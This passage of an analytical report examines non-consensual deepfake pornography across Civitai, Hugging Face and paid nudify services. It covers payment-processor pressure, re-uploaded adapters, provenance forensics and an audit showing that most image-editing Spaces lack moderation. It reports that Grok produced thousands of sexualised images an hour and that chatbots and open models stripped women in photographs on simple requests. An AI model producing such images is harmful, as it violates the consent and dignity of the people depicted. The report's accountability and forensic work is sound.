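Hawkins and colleagues point out that a model complied with the first rule as long as the pictures advertising it were not sexual. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content* (Maiberg, 2025) describes how people exploited this gap. Civitai hosted models of particular people, including private individuals, and separate models for explicit sexual acts. Members of online groups devoted to non-consensual pornography downloaded both kinds and combined them on their own or rented computers. Maiberg, who had been reporting on the site since 2023, concluded that its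 policies had done little to reduce its role in non-consensual pornography.

Payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for a website, had more success. In *Civitai Green Gets an Upgrade*, Civitai (2025) says processors told it in January 2025 to remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments. That spring it banned several categories of sexual content and stopped members from earning money with content showing real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card processor was not satisfied and cut the site off, with card payments due to stop on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off by Credit Card Processor*.

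The day before that deadline, Civitai announced that it was removing every model and picture of a real person, including harmless ones and fan art of film characters. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said the company had to finish the removals within the week. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law on intimate images that President Trump had signed on 19 May.

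Pressure from payment firms explains the ban better than the US Take It Down Act does. The Act is about intimate images, but Civitai also removed non-intimate portraits, and the Act did not take full effect until 2026. Civitai may have acted early to avoid legal trouble, but that would not explain why it had to finish in a week.

Researchers and journalists may still have contributed. 404 Media had reported for well over a year on how people used the site's models, and Maiberg credits its reporting along with the processors' pressure. Payment firms read the news, and bad publicity about a customer is a risk to them. The papers by Hawkins and colleagues and by Wagner and Cetinic came out in the same month as the ban, four months after the processors' ultimatum, so they are very unlikely to have started the process. They are more valuable as a record of what the site had hosted, which would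 otherwise have been hard to reconstruct after the deletions.

The ban removed many models. Maiberg searched for models of real people and found them gone, and people in a Telegram group for non-consensual pornography complained about losing them. More than 100 people had joined a group to archive the site's models, but one member said thousands had disappeared before anyone could save them. 404 Media found that users had re-uploaded some of the removed models to Hugging Face.

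Maiberg also doubted that Civitai could enforce the ban for people who are not famous. Software can compare a picture with photographs of known actors, but it has no reference photographs of a private woman. Although the new rule also covers her, Civitai may never learn that an adapter depicts a real person unless the uploader reveals it or she finds the adapter herself.

### Two sites with one catalogue

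The ban did not bring card payments back. Civitai relied on gift cards and cryptocurrency over the summer, and the number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October, Civitai turned Civitai Green, a version of the site without adult content, into a separate platform with its own currency, and the payment company Stripe agreed to process card payments for the new platform.

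According to Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026), Civitai moved its full catalogue and adult content in April 2026 to a second site, civitai.red, which accepts only cryptocurrency. Sogni competes for Civitai's users, so its description isn't neutral, but Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Civitai's own list of changes, confirms that there are now two sites.

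The separation between civitai.com and civitai.red is mostly in presentation. Since November 2026, an uploader can give a model one title, description and cover picture for civitai.com and another for civitai.red. Civitai checks the civitai.com version for adult content. Both pages lead to the same files and share the same download count and reviews. A payment firm that looks only at civitai.com would see a catalogue without explicit advertising, but could not learn from it what people do with a model after downloading it.

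Civitai still runs bounties, and in November it added paid commissions, in which a member hires a particular creator to make something such as an adapter. The company holds the buyer's Buzz until the buyer accepts the work, and it does not yet charge a fee. Anyone can read a bounty request and object to it. If commissions are private between buyer and creator, that informal check disappears, and no one else except Civitai will be able to see what people are ordering.

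Civitai made two smaller changes to its checks in October 2026. It stopped checking the captions that members attach to training pictures and now checks only the trigger word, which activates an adapter. A caption could name the person in the picture, so the company gave up a possible clue to whom an adapter depicts. Civitai also began refusing any file already live on another creator's page, to protect creators from copying. The same technique could stop people from re-uploading an adapter that the site had deleted, if the site kept a fingerprint of the file.

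The Take It Down Act was in full effect by June 2026. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones (Dupree, Hanlon and Laub, 2026, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now in Full Effect*). It also requires services that host their users' content to take such images down (Rosenfeld and Myers, 2025, *2025 Take It Down Act*), which matters for Civitai's picture galleries. An adapter is not itself an image, however, so a company that hosted an adapter of the woman but no sexual pictures of her could reasonably argue that the Act did not require it to delete the file. Civitai's own rule now protects her better than the Act does, but the company can change that rule whenever it likes.

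### Whether the marketplace bears most of the responsibility

Besides storing files, Civitai gave people who made models of celebrities an audience, let other members reward them, and hosted guides that explained how few pictures were needed to train an adapter. A 2024 study by Wei and colleagues, which Ghosh and colleagues summarise, examined 87,000 models and 2 million images on the site and found that people who made abusive content often became more prominent there. The developer of a base model had no comparable relationship with these users.

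Civitai did pay for deepfakes, as it has been accused of doing, but the sums were small. All the "Celebrity" models together had received about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents per model. Bounties paid an average of $5.30 for non-explicit content and $6.00 for explicit content, although some members seem to have paid extra through other channels. Few people can have made a living from these models. Attention probably motivated more of them than money did, and the site's design provided that too.

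The evidence about what Civitai knew is stronger. The company displayed a notice on some bounties saying that the request involved a real person and that only non-sexual pictures were allowed. Ghosh and colleagues found it on 85.6% of the non-explicit deepfake requests and 58.3% of the explicit ones, or about 270 of the 323 in total. They present the missing notices as a failure of enforcement. But the notices that did appear are more damaging to the company, because they show that either the member or the site's software had already identified the request as involving a real person. Civitai left those bounties open, and it cannot claim, as it could about a download, that it had no way of knowing.

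Civitai could also act against misuse. It prohibited photorealistic models of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found none on the site. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse images. Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) says that when payment processors asked it to prohibit new categories of content in April 2025, the company had the checks working within hours.

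Enforcement against models of adults would have been easier than the size of the catalogue suggests. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded a "Celebrity" model, and half of them had uploaded just one. The other half, about 1,400 accounts, had uploaded 96% of the models, including 975 from a single account. Civitai could feasibly have warned or banned those 1,400 accounts. Reviewing only the most popular models would have missed most of the downloads, since the top hundred accounted for less than a tenth of them.

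Civitai can argue that it hosts a large amount of lawful creative work. About 93% of the bounties did not ask for a real person, and the largest non-sexual category, at 30%, was fictional characters. Sexual content made up nearly half, but pictures of invented adults raise different concerns from pictures of someone who never agreed to them. Justin Maier, the founder, has defended the site as part of open-source AI. Goldman, who interviewed Maier for the technology publication VentureBeat, described the company as "walking a fine line" between the promise of open source and the problems of adult content on a large scale.

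A complete ban also penalizes people who did nothing wrong. Civitai's deletions in May 2025 included models that people used for harmless fan art. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a narrower rule that would allow models of real people if the uploader could prove consent, and Civitai says it is working on ways to verify it. An uploader's word would not be enough. When other members questioned whether one bounty was ethical, the man who had posted it replied that the pictures were of his wife. Nobody could check this, and she had no part in the discussion.

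The defence is strong for the catalogue as a whole but weak for the models of real people, because Civitai could remove those and keep the rest, as it eventually did. Of the companies in the chain, Civitai bears the most responsibility for the trade in these adapters up to May 2025. It could see who was uploading them, had recognised the danger in its rules, and could delete them. OctoML and Stability could restrict only what people did on the site, and the base model's developer could not remove anyone's adapter.

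That conclusion doesn't extend to every fake picture, because the people who made sexual images at home chose to do so and bear more of the blame for them than any company. If Civitai had banned the adapters from the start, some of these people would have found them elsewhere, though smaller, less convenient sites would have attracted fewer people.

### Payment firms and the duty to give reasons

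Even someone who welcomes the ban can object to how it came about. The payment firms made the most important decision in Civitai's history without having to explain it to anyone outside the negotiations. The main public account of what they demanded is Civitai's own posts about the ultimatum and the cut-off, which don't name the processors and were written for customers who were angry about the result.

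On that account, the processors wanted all adult content gone in January, including pictures of people who don't exist, but a non-sexual model of a private woman could have stayed on the site. Consent was therefore not their main concern. The rule about real people came four months later, from prospective new partners. Fortunately, it protected women, but firms that give no reasons for their demands could drop it just as quietly.

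Payment firms can reply that no business has to serve every customer, and that handling money for a site that might be breaking the law exposes them to risk. In 2025 the attorneys general of 47 American states and territories also wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. They complained that sellers of deepfake intimate images were taking payments through these companies, and urged the companies to look for and remove such sellers.

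The letter makes payment firms more answerable to officials for serving sites that sold fake nudes, but nobody with comparable authority asks why they refuse lawful sites. An artist whose fan art disappeared has no contract with the processor and nowhere to appeal. A few firms can also affect a whole market. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art, a Civitai competitor, restricted pornographic content and models of celebrities under similar pressure. Payment firms could publish their rules, tell a site which one it has broken and hear an appeal, and still be free to turn customers away.

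Payment companies also have power over a site only as long as it needs them. In October 2025 Civitai wrote that it had "decided to stop asking" for permission and planned software that would let anyone run their own version of the site, beyond the reach of payment processors and governments. According to Sogni, the full catalogue already relies on cryptocurrency payments. Card companies still influence what appears on civitai.com, where the content is mildest, but have given up most of their influence over civitai.red.

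The woman could not have used this power at any stage. She is not a customer of the processor, and it has no procedure for hearing from her. If the adapter depicting her was among those Civitai deleted in May 2025, she benefited from a negotiation she knew nothing about. If someone had already saved a copy, the processor could not control what happened to it.

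## Deleted models re-uploaded to Hugging Face: tracing where a file came from

In May 2025, payment firms forced Civitai to delete at least 50,000 models of real people. By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found them under names such as "LORA" and "Test model". An actress searching the site for her own name would not have found them. Showing that such a file is a model of a particular person requires tracing where it came from, and the tracing methods differ a good deal in what they can prove.

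### How a journalist found the copies

Civitai users began saving models in early May, when the company first indicated that its rules would change, and organised the work on Discord. By July their channel had hundreds of members, some of whom were sharing software that uploaded models to Hugging Face in batches. The group also kept an index on a separate website. Entering a deleted model's name, old Civitai address or hash (a code computed from the file's contents) brought up a page with sample pictures and links to copies on Hugging Face. The copies had meaningless names, which hid them from the people they depicted, but anyone who knew about the index could still find them.

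Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, the University of Zurich researchers who had studied Civitai's catalogue, gave 404 Media a spreadsheet with the names, old addresses and hashes of the deleted models. 404 Media found the copies by looking these up in the same index. The count is probably too low because it leaves out any copy that the archivists had not listed. Still, it is only about a tenth of the number of models Civitai deleted, which suggests that most of them had not reappeared on Hugging Face two months later.

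The vast majority depicted female celebrities. Two depicted Vladimir Putin, and someone might reasonably want those for satire.

### What a matching hash proves

Civitai identifies each file by its SHA-256 hash, a number of 256 binary digits usually written as 64 characters. SHA-256 is a public procedure that computes this number from a file of any size. It cuts the file into 64-byte blocks, padding the last one, and starts from a fixed number. It scrambles that number together with the first block in 64 rounds of arithmetic, then does the same with the result and each following block. The result after the last block is the hash.

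Anyone who runs the procedure on the same file gets the same hash, even if the file has been renamed, because the name is not part of its contents. Two different files could in theory share a hash, but there are about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Among 2 million unrelated files, roughly the number of models on Hugging Face, the chance that any two would match by accident is below one in 10⁶⁴. Two files with the same hash are therefore almost certainly identical.

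Hashing scrambles its input, so files that differ only slightly have completely different hashes. The hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If someone saves an adapter in another format, rounds its numbers, edits a description stored in the file or trains it for one more step, the hash no longer matches, even though the adapter still produces the same face. By contrast, Microsoft designed PhotoDNA, which Thiel used to search LAION-5B for abuse images, to recognise a picture after small changes.

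A hash match leads to the old Civitai listing, which usually named the person depicted and showed the account that uploaded the model. The Hugging Face page shows a second account, which may belong to someone else, and neither account has to use a real name. A hash match is therefore more likely to identify the woman an adapter depicts than the person who made it.

Finding exact copies required only Civitai's list of hashes and Hugging Face's files, but it was two academics and a journalist who brought them together. A hash list would miss every altered copy, but the archivists had some reason to upload exact ones, because their own index looked models up by hash. Child-safety organisations already share hash lists of abuse images with companies, and LAION used theirs to clean its dataset. Two model hosts could technically do the same with adapters of real people. They would have to agree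 on what belongs on the list, and the models of Putin show that they might not.

### What Hugging Face did when told

Hugging Face did not reply to several requests for comment from 404 Media. About a week later, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a report by the AI news site Transformer, found that the models were still up. Just a few accounts seemed to have done much of the uploading, and one mentioned the archive project in its profile.

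Before publishing, Transformer sent Hugging Face the address of every model it had reviewed. The company's head of communications replied that its team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and invited people to report it. She did not respond when asked whether the company was looking for such models itself. By 24 July Hugging Face had removed some of the listed models. Those that remained included a video model of an actress, with a description that mentioned a film released when she was 15. The company had not banned the most active uploaders, and a brief second search found many more of their models.

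Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content "created without explicit consent". Dozens of the models that Transformer found had explicit file names, so they clearly broke this rule. The case against an adapter called "Test model" is less clear, because 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade models of real people. But the company had previously read its terms more broadly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder took down one of the Xi models partly on the ground that the terms prohibited impersonation without consent. Hugging Face left up similar models of Joe Biden. If it had applied the impersonation rule consistently, the rule would have covered nearly all of the 5,000 re-uploads.

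Hugging Face can be excused for missing these adapters before the two reports, because its staff could not have spotted them by browsing the catalogue, and software that detects explicit pictures cannot inspect an adapter, which contains no picture. But after the reports, the company had a list of addresses and a short list of accounts. It acted on some of the addresses and, as far as Transformer could see, none of the accounts.

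In June 2026, Transformer reported in *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making fake nudes of named American politicians and officials. The European research group AI Forensics pointed out in *Unmoderated by Design*, its July 2026 audit of image tools run on the site, that the company's own policies prohibit such images. That month Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive to ask how a person could notify the company that a model it hosted had been used to make intimate images of them (Hassan, 2026). She asked for an answer by 20 August.

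The woman whose photographs were used to train an adapter would have trouble using any such procedure, because she needs the file's address to report it and can't find it if the file has a neutral name. A host would help her more by accepting a picture or a name and searching for the file itself.

### Declared base models and the shape of an adapter

When a file's hash matches nothing, an investigator can look at what its uploader has declared. Hugging Face lets uploaders tag a model with the name of its base model and whether it is a fine-tuned version, an adapter, a merge or a compressed copy. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these tags to draw family trees, including one in which an IBM language model has 146 declared descendants over five generations.

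A tag is only the uploader's statement, so it may be wrong, and it is often missing. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that more than 60% of Hugging Face's models lacked information about their origin. Somebody disguising an adapter has little reason to fill in the tag. A correct tag leads to the base model and the account that published it, which usually belongs to a company or a well-known fine-tuner. The woman needs to trace the file in the opposite direction, because the base model's publisher had no part in choosing her face.

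The adapter's dimensions provide a clue to its base model even if its description is false. Each pair of tables in an adapter has to fit a particular table in the base model. The tables that take in the user's text are 768 numbers wide in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2,048 wide in Stable Diffusion XL, so an adapter with the narrower tables cannot work with the XL model. By checking all the dimensions and the layers they belong to, an investigator can usually tell which family of models the adapter fits.

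An adapter's dimensions do not show which member of a model family it was trained on, because fine-tuning a model leaves its dimensions unchanged. An adapter trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fits hundreds of altered versions of that model equally well. Most of the adapters that Transformer discusses were labelled in their names or descriptions as being for two pornographic image generators, but their dimensions alone would not distinguish those generators from the general models behind them. Unrelated models can also share a design. Horwitz and colleagues cite three well-known image-recognition models that have the same architecture but no common ancestor. The dimensions therefore narrow down the model family, but they cannot identify an account or a person.

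### Comparing the weights

The weights themselves contain better evidence. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's numbers only a little, so the result stays closer to its parent than to an unrelated model of the same design. Horwitz and colleagues measure the distance between two models u and v as

ℓ(u, v) = (1/L) Σ ‖uₗ − vₗ‖

where L is the number of layers, and uₗ and vₗ are the tables of weights in layer l. In a test with 21 models, this distance rose almost exactly in line with the number of steps between two models in the family tree.

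For a model with an adapter merged into it, a more precise test is available. The merged model differs from its base by the adapter's low-rank correction, in which every row is a mixture of the same few rows. Here is an example with one table of nine numbers:

| Row | Base model | Suspect file | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 2.1, 0.2, 1.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 0 | 1.2, 3.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 |
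| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.3, 1.6, 2.9 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 |

The suspect file looks unremarkable by itself. After subtraction, every row of the difference is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), so the difference has rank 1, as it would if someone had merged a rank-1 adapter. An unrelated base model with the same dimensions would almost certainly give three rows without this pattern. A table of nine numbers could show a pattern by chance, but a real one may have 768 rows, and if all of them are mixtures of the same eight rows, coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

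Subtraction shows that two models are related without showing which came first. To find the direction, Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values dominate a set of numbers:

k = average of (w − μ)⁴ ÷ [average of (w − μ)²]²

Here w is a weight and μ is the mean of the weights. If six of eight weights are 0 and the others are 3 and −3, the score is 4; if four are 1 and four are −1, the score is 1. The score tends to rise while a model trains on a large general collection and to fall while it specialises. Someone must therefore specify which kind of training took place, or the program may label the child model as the parent. The program then combines distance and direction, and picks the set of links that fits them best.

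Horwitz and colleagues tried this on more than 500 models, most of which they had fine-tuned themselves from image-recognition models. A link counted as correct only if its direction was also right. For adapters of varying rank, the program recovered every link. It got 96% right when all the adapters had the same rank, 94% for full fine-tuning, and 83% for a mixture of the two, the case closest to a real platform. The researchers also made the task easier by telling the program how many separate families to look for.

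They then used it on Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5, because the documentation records how those versions descend from one another. The program recovered three of the four links, but it identified version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 when the two are siblings. An error like this would hardly matter to someone trying to show that a file derives from Stable Diffusion, but it could matter a lot in court if different companies had released the two versions. Comparing weights also could not have settled the dispute over version 1.5, which was about who was entitled to publish it.

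The methods work best together. Suppose Civitai deleted the adapter of the woman, an investigator kept a copy, and three files later appeared on Hugging Face.

| File on Hugging Face | Hash | Comparison with the saved adapter | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adapter under a new name | Matches | Unnecessary | An exact copy |
| The adapter with a new description stored inside it | Does not match | The tables of weights are identical | The same adapter in a different file |
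| A full-size model with the adapter merged in | Does not match | Subtracting the base model leaves the adapter's correction | A model made with the adapter |

The third row would be harder in practice if someone had merged several adapters, because subtraction would then give their sum. Horwitz and colleagues have done only preliminary work on models with more than one parent and have not tried their method on millions of files.

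Keeping the adapter is also risky. A host can find exact copies using only a list of hashes, which nobody can use to recreate the woman's face. But to find altered copies, somebody has to keep a working model of her. If researchers or platforms kept 50,000 such models to look for others, a leak would undo much of what the deletions achieved. Child-safety organisations handle a similar risk by limiting access to a few bodies with legal permission, but no body has that role for adapters of adults.

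### Family trees of a whole platform

Laufer and colleagues examined 1.86 million models, nearly everything public on Hugging Face at the time. FLUX.1-dev, an image model from Black Forest Labs, had the most declared children, so image models are well represented. Some branches ran to nearly 40 generations, but most downloads are of models close to the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from the site, found that models two or more derivations from their base received 7% of downloads.

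Derived models tend to come with less information than the models they were built from. When a parent model and its child both have a model card, the document that describes a model and its risks, the parent's card is on average about twice as long. About 30% of derived models have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". A fine-tuner who keeps the default text has disclosed very little, but this may be laziness more often than concealment, since the software writes the card for them.

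The trees include only relationships that uploaders declared, so the re-uploaded adapters with meaningless names would mostly be missing or appear as models without parents. Laufer and colleagues also compared related models using their descriptive data rather than their weights, leaving adapters and mergers out of that analysis. They found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, so an investigator who relied on similar descriptions could easily mistake a sibling for an ancestor.

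Cen and colleagues map a different kind of dependency between organisations. They ranked organisations by how far upstream they stood in the supply of models, and Hugging Face was among the six furthest downstream of those with enough recorded ties. This makes sense given the many developers that provide models to it. For misuse, though, Hugging Face is upstream of everyone who downloads a file from it. The analysis also leaves out individuals such as the archivists.

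### How licence terms disappear

Where a file came from matters legally if the models it derives from came with conditions that later users must pass on, as the first versions of Stable Diffusion did. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in about 48,000 (15%) of 320,065 links between a parent model and a model derived from it. These changes tended to replace licences that restrict how people may use the model, including Stable Diffusion's, with licences that have fewer such restrictions or none.

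This happened even though developers of popular models were adding conditions to their licences. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that licences allowing any use were losing their share of downloads, mostly to licences with acceptable-use policies. Both findings can be true if companies put restrictions in the licences for their base models and fine-tuners drop them.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced licences through 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model on Hugging Face to an application on GitHub. They call it licence laundering when a file with no declared licence acquires one further down the chain, or when one type of licence replaces another. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one link had no declared licence. For example, ImageNet-1K, a widely used collection of pictures for training image-recognition models, declares no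 licence, but 208 of the 243 models trained on it do.

Where every link in the chain had a licence, permissive terms, which require little more than credit, were kept through to the application in 95.1% of cases. Every category of licence with real obligations was kept in less than 7%. Licences written for AI models, including the OpenRAIL type used for Stable Diffusion, were kept from model to application 4.2% of the time and were usually replaced by permissive ones. None of the 89 models trained on wukong100m, another picture dataset, kept the dataset's ban on commercial use.

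The 95.1% figure overstates how faithfully people pass on permissive terms. If developers label nearly everything permissive, those terms will seem to have been passed on even when nobody checked the original. A changed label is not always a breach either, because it is unsettled whether a model must carry the terms of the dataset it was trained on. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that they track labels rather than legal status.

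The study by Jewitt and colleagues is also only indirect evidence about the adapters in this case. Each chain it examines has exactly one model, so it does not measure what happens when someone fine-tunes a base model and passes the result on. It covers only models that declare their training data, about 7.1% of those on Hugging Face, and mostly popular ones. An adapter trained on a woman's private photographs is very unlikely to be among them. Jewitt and colleagues also cite earlier work by Stalnaker and colleagues, who found no recognisable licence tag on 65% of models across the platform.

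Restoring the missing labels could make a difference to a company that builds a service on someone else's model, though it would not stop an individual who intends to ignore them. If the label permits all uses, the company can argue that it never saw a prohibition on harassment or sexual images. That excuse would fail if the restriction had been included with the file, even though Henderson and Lemley doubt that the licence could be enforced in court.

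### What ancestry leaves out

Suppose every method succeeds for the woman's adapter. The file called "Test model" is an exact copy of one that Civitai deleted, its dimensions fit Stable Diffusion 1.5, and that model's documentation leads to LAION's list of pictures. An investigator would then know the base model, the companies behind it and a dataset, but not who put the adapter back online, because copying a file leaves no trace in its weights. For the same reason, Hugging Face does not appear in the ancestry of models it only stores.

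But the re-uploader bears more responsibility than most of the people whose work went into the file. Civitai had just removed the adapter under a rule against depicting real people, and giving it a meaningless name suggests that the re-uploader knew Hugging Face might not allow it either. The hobbyist who trained it may have done so while Civitai still allowed such models, but still chose to make a stranger's face available to anyone. A hash cannot show whether the hobbyist had any part in the second upload.

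To identify the person behind an account, the woman needs records that only the host holds, such as an email address or connection logs. Even with those records, she may not be able to identify a fine-tuner who used a false name and a disposable email address. She can still reach Hugging Face, a company with a known name and address. It has a policy on consent, and since July 2025 it has had a list of files and accounts to check against that policy.

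## Hugging Face Spaces and paid nudify sites: when a model is run as a service

In 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 re-uploaded models of real people on Hugging Face. The company was only storing these files, so anyone who wanted a picture had to download a model and run it elsewhere. Hugging Face also offers Spaces, web pages where visitors can use a model that often runs on the company's own computers. To a visitor, an image-editing Space works much like a paid nudify site, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. In both cases, whoever operates the model cannot say that it does not know what happened to the model after a download.

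### Storing a model and running it

To make a fake nude of a woman on his own computer, a stranger would need a graphics card, the right software, a base model and perhaps an adapter trained on her face. In an image-editing Space, he only has to upload one photograph of her and type the change he wants. The model takes her likeness from the photograph, so nobody has to train an adapter. The supply chain therefore no longer includes the hobbyist who would have trained one, or the file with her name on it, which was the only thing she might have found and reported.

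At least three parties supply a Space.

| Party | What it supplies | How it could prevent a fake nude |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The weights | By choosing, before release, what the model learns |
| Space author | The code that passes the visitor's photograph and instruction to the model and returns the picture | By checking the request or the result |
| Hugging Face | The page, its place in the search results and usually the computing power | By requiring checks or taking the Space offline |

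Some Spaces may also send the work to another company's computers.

A Space author's code can check the instruction and photograph before the model receives them (input moderation) and the finished picture before the visitor sees it (output moderation). Stable Diffusion's download included an output filter that people could switch off on their own machines. The same filter is more effective in a Space because visitors cannot change the code behind the page.

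When Hugging Face takes a Space offline, it stops working for everyone, but deleting a stored model doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. Someone else can build a new Space around the same model, but Hugging Face can take that one offline too. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, writes that the AI industry treats the company as "neutral plumbing". That description fits file storage better than Spaces, because the company may own the machine that generates a Space's images.

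### Safeguards in the code and in the models

AI Forensics audited Spaces for its July 2026 report by looking for safeguards in the code, testing what the models could do, and then recording what visitors asked for.

The code review started with the most-liked Spaces in 14 generative tasks on 25 June, up to 100 per task. A language model, GLM-5.2, then analysed the source code of those that output images or video. In a letter to Hugging Face published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan put the number reviewed at nearly 500. Only 3%, or about 15 Spaces, showed any output moderation, and most of those relied on Stable Diffusion's old filter. None checked the instructions or photographs that visitors submitted.

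The review covered only the Spaces' own code, so it would miss a safeguard inside the model or at an outside company that does the computing. Some Spaces may also have had little need for a filter, for example if they only sharpened photographs. AI Forensics warns that the language model, GLM-5.2, may have misread some of the code, but gives no error rate. Even if it had missed four out of every five filters, 85% of the Spaces would still have had none.

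AI Forensics acknowledged that missing filters would hardly matter if the models couldn't produce explicit pictures, so it tested the models behind the image-editing Spaces ranked highest by default on Hugging Face. It gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a plain six-word instruction to show her topless. Seven of the nine models produced such an image. The researchers did not try deceptive prompts on the other two.

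AI Forensics tested nine models rather than Spaces, and chose them by a "relevance" ranking. That ranking may not match the number of visitors, although Stan called the nine the most popular tools and *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) called them the most used. The sample is small, but one successful picture is enough to prove that a model can do this, and someone browsing the image-editing category was likely to come across these models first.

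Stan contrasts them with Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which refuse such requests, though not always. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites reporting by WIRED that people had used both chatbots to strip women in photographs down to bikinis.

The same paper describes a much larger failure at xAI, whose chatbot Grok posts pictures directly on X. In a 24-hour analysis, the independent researcher Genevieve Oh found that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. On 9 January 2026, X restricted the chatbot to paying subscribers, but journalists found that non-subscribers could still use the image model through Grok's website and mobile app. Unlike developers who release open weights, xAI had control over its model, but for weeks it did not use that control to stop the pictures.

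### What visitors asked for

Earlier researchers had counted files and downloads, but nobody outside Hugging Face had a collection of the requests that people made in Spaces. To fill this gap, AI Forensics used the third step of the audit to put up its own image-editing Spaces and record what visitors submitted. Nothing in the Spaces' names or descriptions suggested sexual use. Every visitor received a generic error message instead of a picture.

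In a week, the researchers collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 sorted them, partly to spare the researchers from reading them all. AI Forensics published the results as percentages, some of them percentages of other percentages. Converted to approximate counts, they look like this:

| Type of request | Published figure | Approximate count | Share of all 1,081 |
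|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 | 73% |
| Undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 | 61% |
| The same, where that person is a woman | 95% of the previous row | 622 | 58% |
| Sexual and targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 | 4.9% |
| Involving a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 | 3.6% |

The other 292 or so requests were ordinary edits, such as removing a background or restoring an old picture.

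The low number of recognisable people contrasts with Civitai, where researchers found tens of thousands of models tagged "Celebrity". This is probably because training an adapter takes effort and a public figure's adapter has a large audience, while an editing model needs only one photograph of anybody. Private women like the one in the example may therefore be at much greater risk from editing services than one would guess from the number of adapters.

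AI Forensics says it could not tell how many of the ordinary people in the pictures were real and how many were AI-generated. In its ethics notes, however, it says visitors who submitted such requests were "highly likely" to be trying to make non-consensual content of a real person. That is probably true of many of them, but the audit did not establish it for any particular request. Some visitors could have uploaded a picture of themselves or of a consenting partner. The 655 requests are therefore best treated as possible rather than confirmed attempts at NCII.

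Errors in the automated sorting would distort the smallest categories most. AI Forensics checked a subset by hand but does not publish the error rate. If Gemma 4 had wrongly flagged 1% of the other sexual requests as involving minors, those mistakes would account for about seven of the 53 requests in that category. Some requests were clear because they stated a child's age. In others, the model had to judge age from a picture, which is hard with teenagers, even for people.

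### Whether 73% is a lower bound

AI Forensics argues that 73% is a lower bound on the explicit content that such Spaces process, because its own test Spaces did not advertise sexual use. This is reasonable for Spaces that do advertise it, which presumably attract a higher share of sexual requests. The test Spaces also carried a notice telling visitors not to submit personal information or content they had no rights to, which may have deterred some people.

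For ordinary image-editing Spaces, the true share could be lower than 73%. After seeing the error message, someone who had asked to undress a woman may have suspected a filter and reworded the request several times, while someone who wanted a background removed could have gone to another site. AI Forensics removed duplicates, but a reworded request would count as new. To protect visitors' privacy, it recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so it cannot tell how many people made the 789 sexual requests.

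New Spaces may also attract unusual visitors, because people whose requests were refused elsewhere have more reason to try a new tool than people who want ordinary edits. Sampling error is a smaller concern. It would be under three percentage points either way if the submissions were independent, but repeat attempts by one visitor are not independent.

The 73% is therefore a reasonable estimate for a few unbranded Spaces in one week, but it can't be relied on as a minimum for anything else. It doesn't describe all of Hugging Face's 1.5 million Spaces, many of which don't involve images. But even if the share for ordinary image editors were half as high, more than a third of their requests would be sexual.

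The test Spaces made no pictures, so the experiment measured only what people asked for. The model test suggests that many of them would have succeeded in a working Space. Combining the two tests would not give a success rate, because the model test used one instruction and one picture, while many of the real requests were far more explicit.

### Hugging Face's reply

Hugging Face reportedly told WIRED that screening the prompts or pictures in every Space was technically impossible. It also acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on this. Hassan quotes both statements in her letter.

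The technical argument has some merit. When OctoML filtered the pictures it generated for Civitai, every request went through one company's system. But each Space runs its own author's program, and these programs may handle text, sound or pictures differently, so it would be hard to make one filter work for all of them.

Hugging Face could address the abuse that AI Forensics documented without filtering every Space. It already groups image-editing Spaces into a category, and could require an output check for any Space that appears there or uses its computing power. The experiment also showed that a Space's author can record every request the Space receives. Authors who don't know how people use their Spaces could therefore find out, and Hugging Face could require them to do so.

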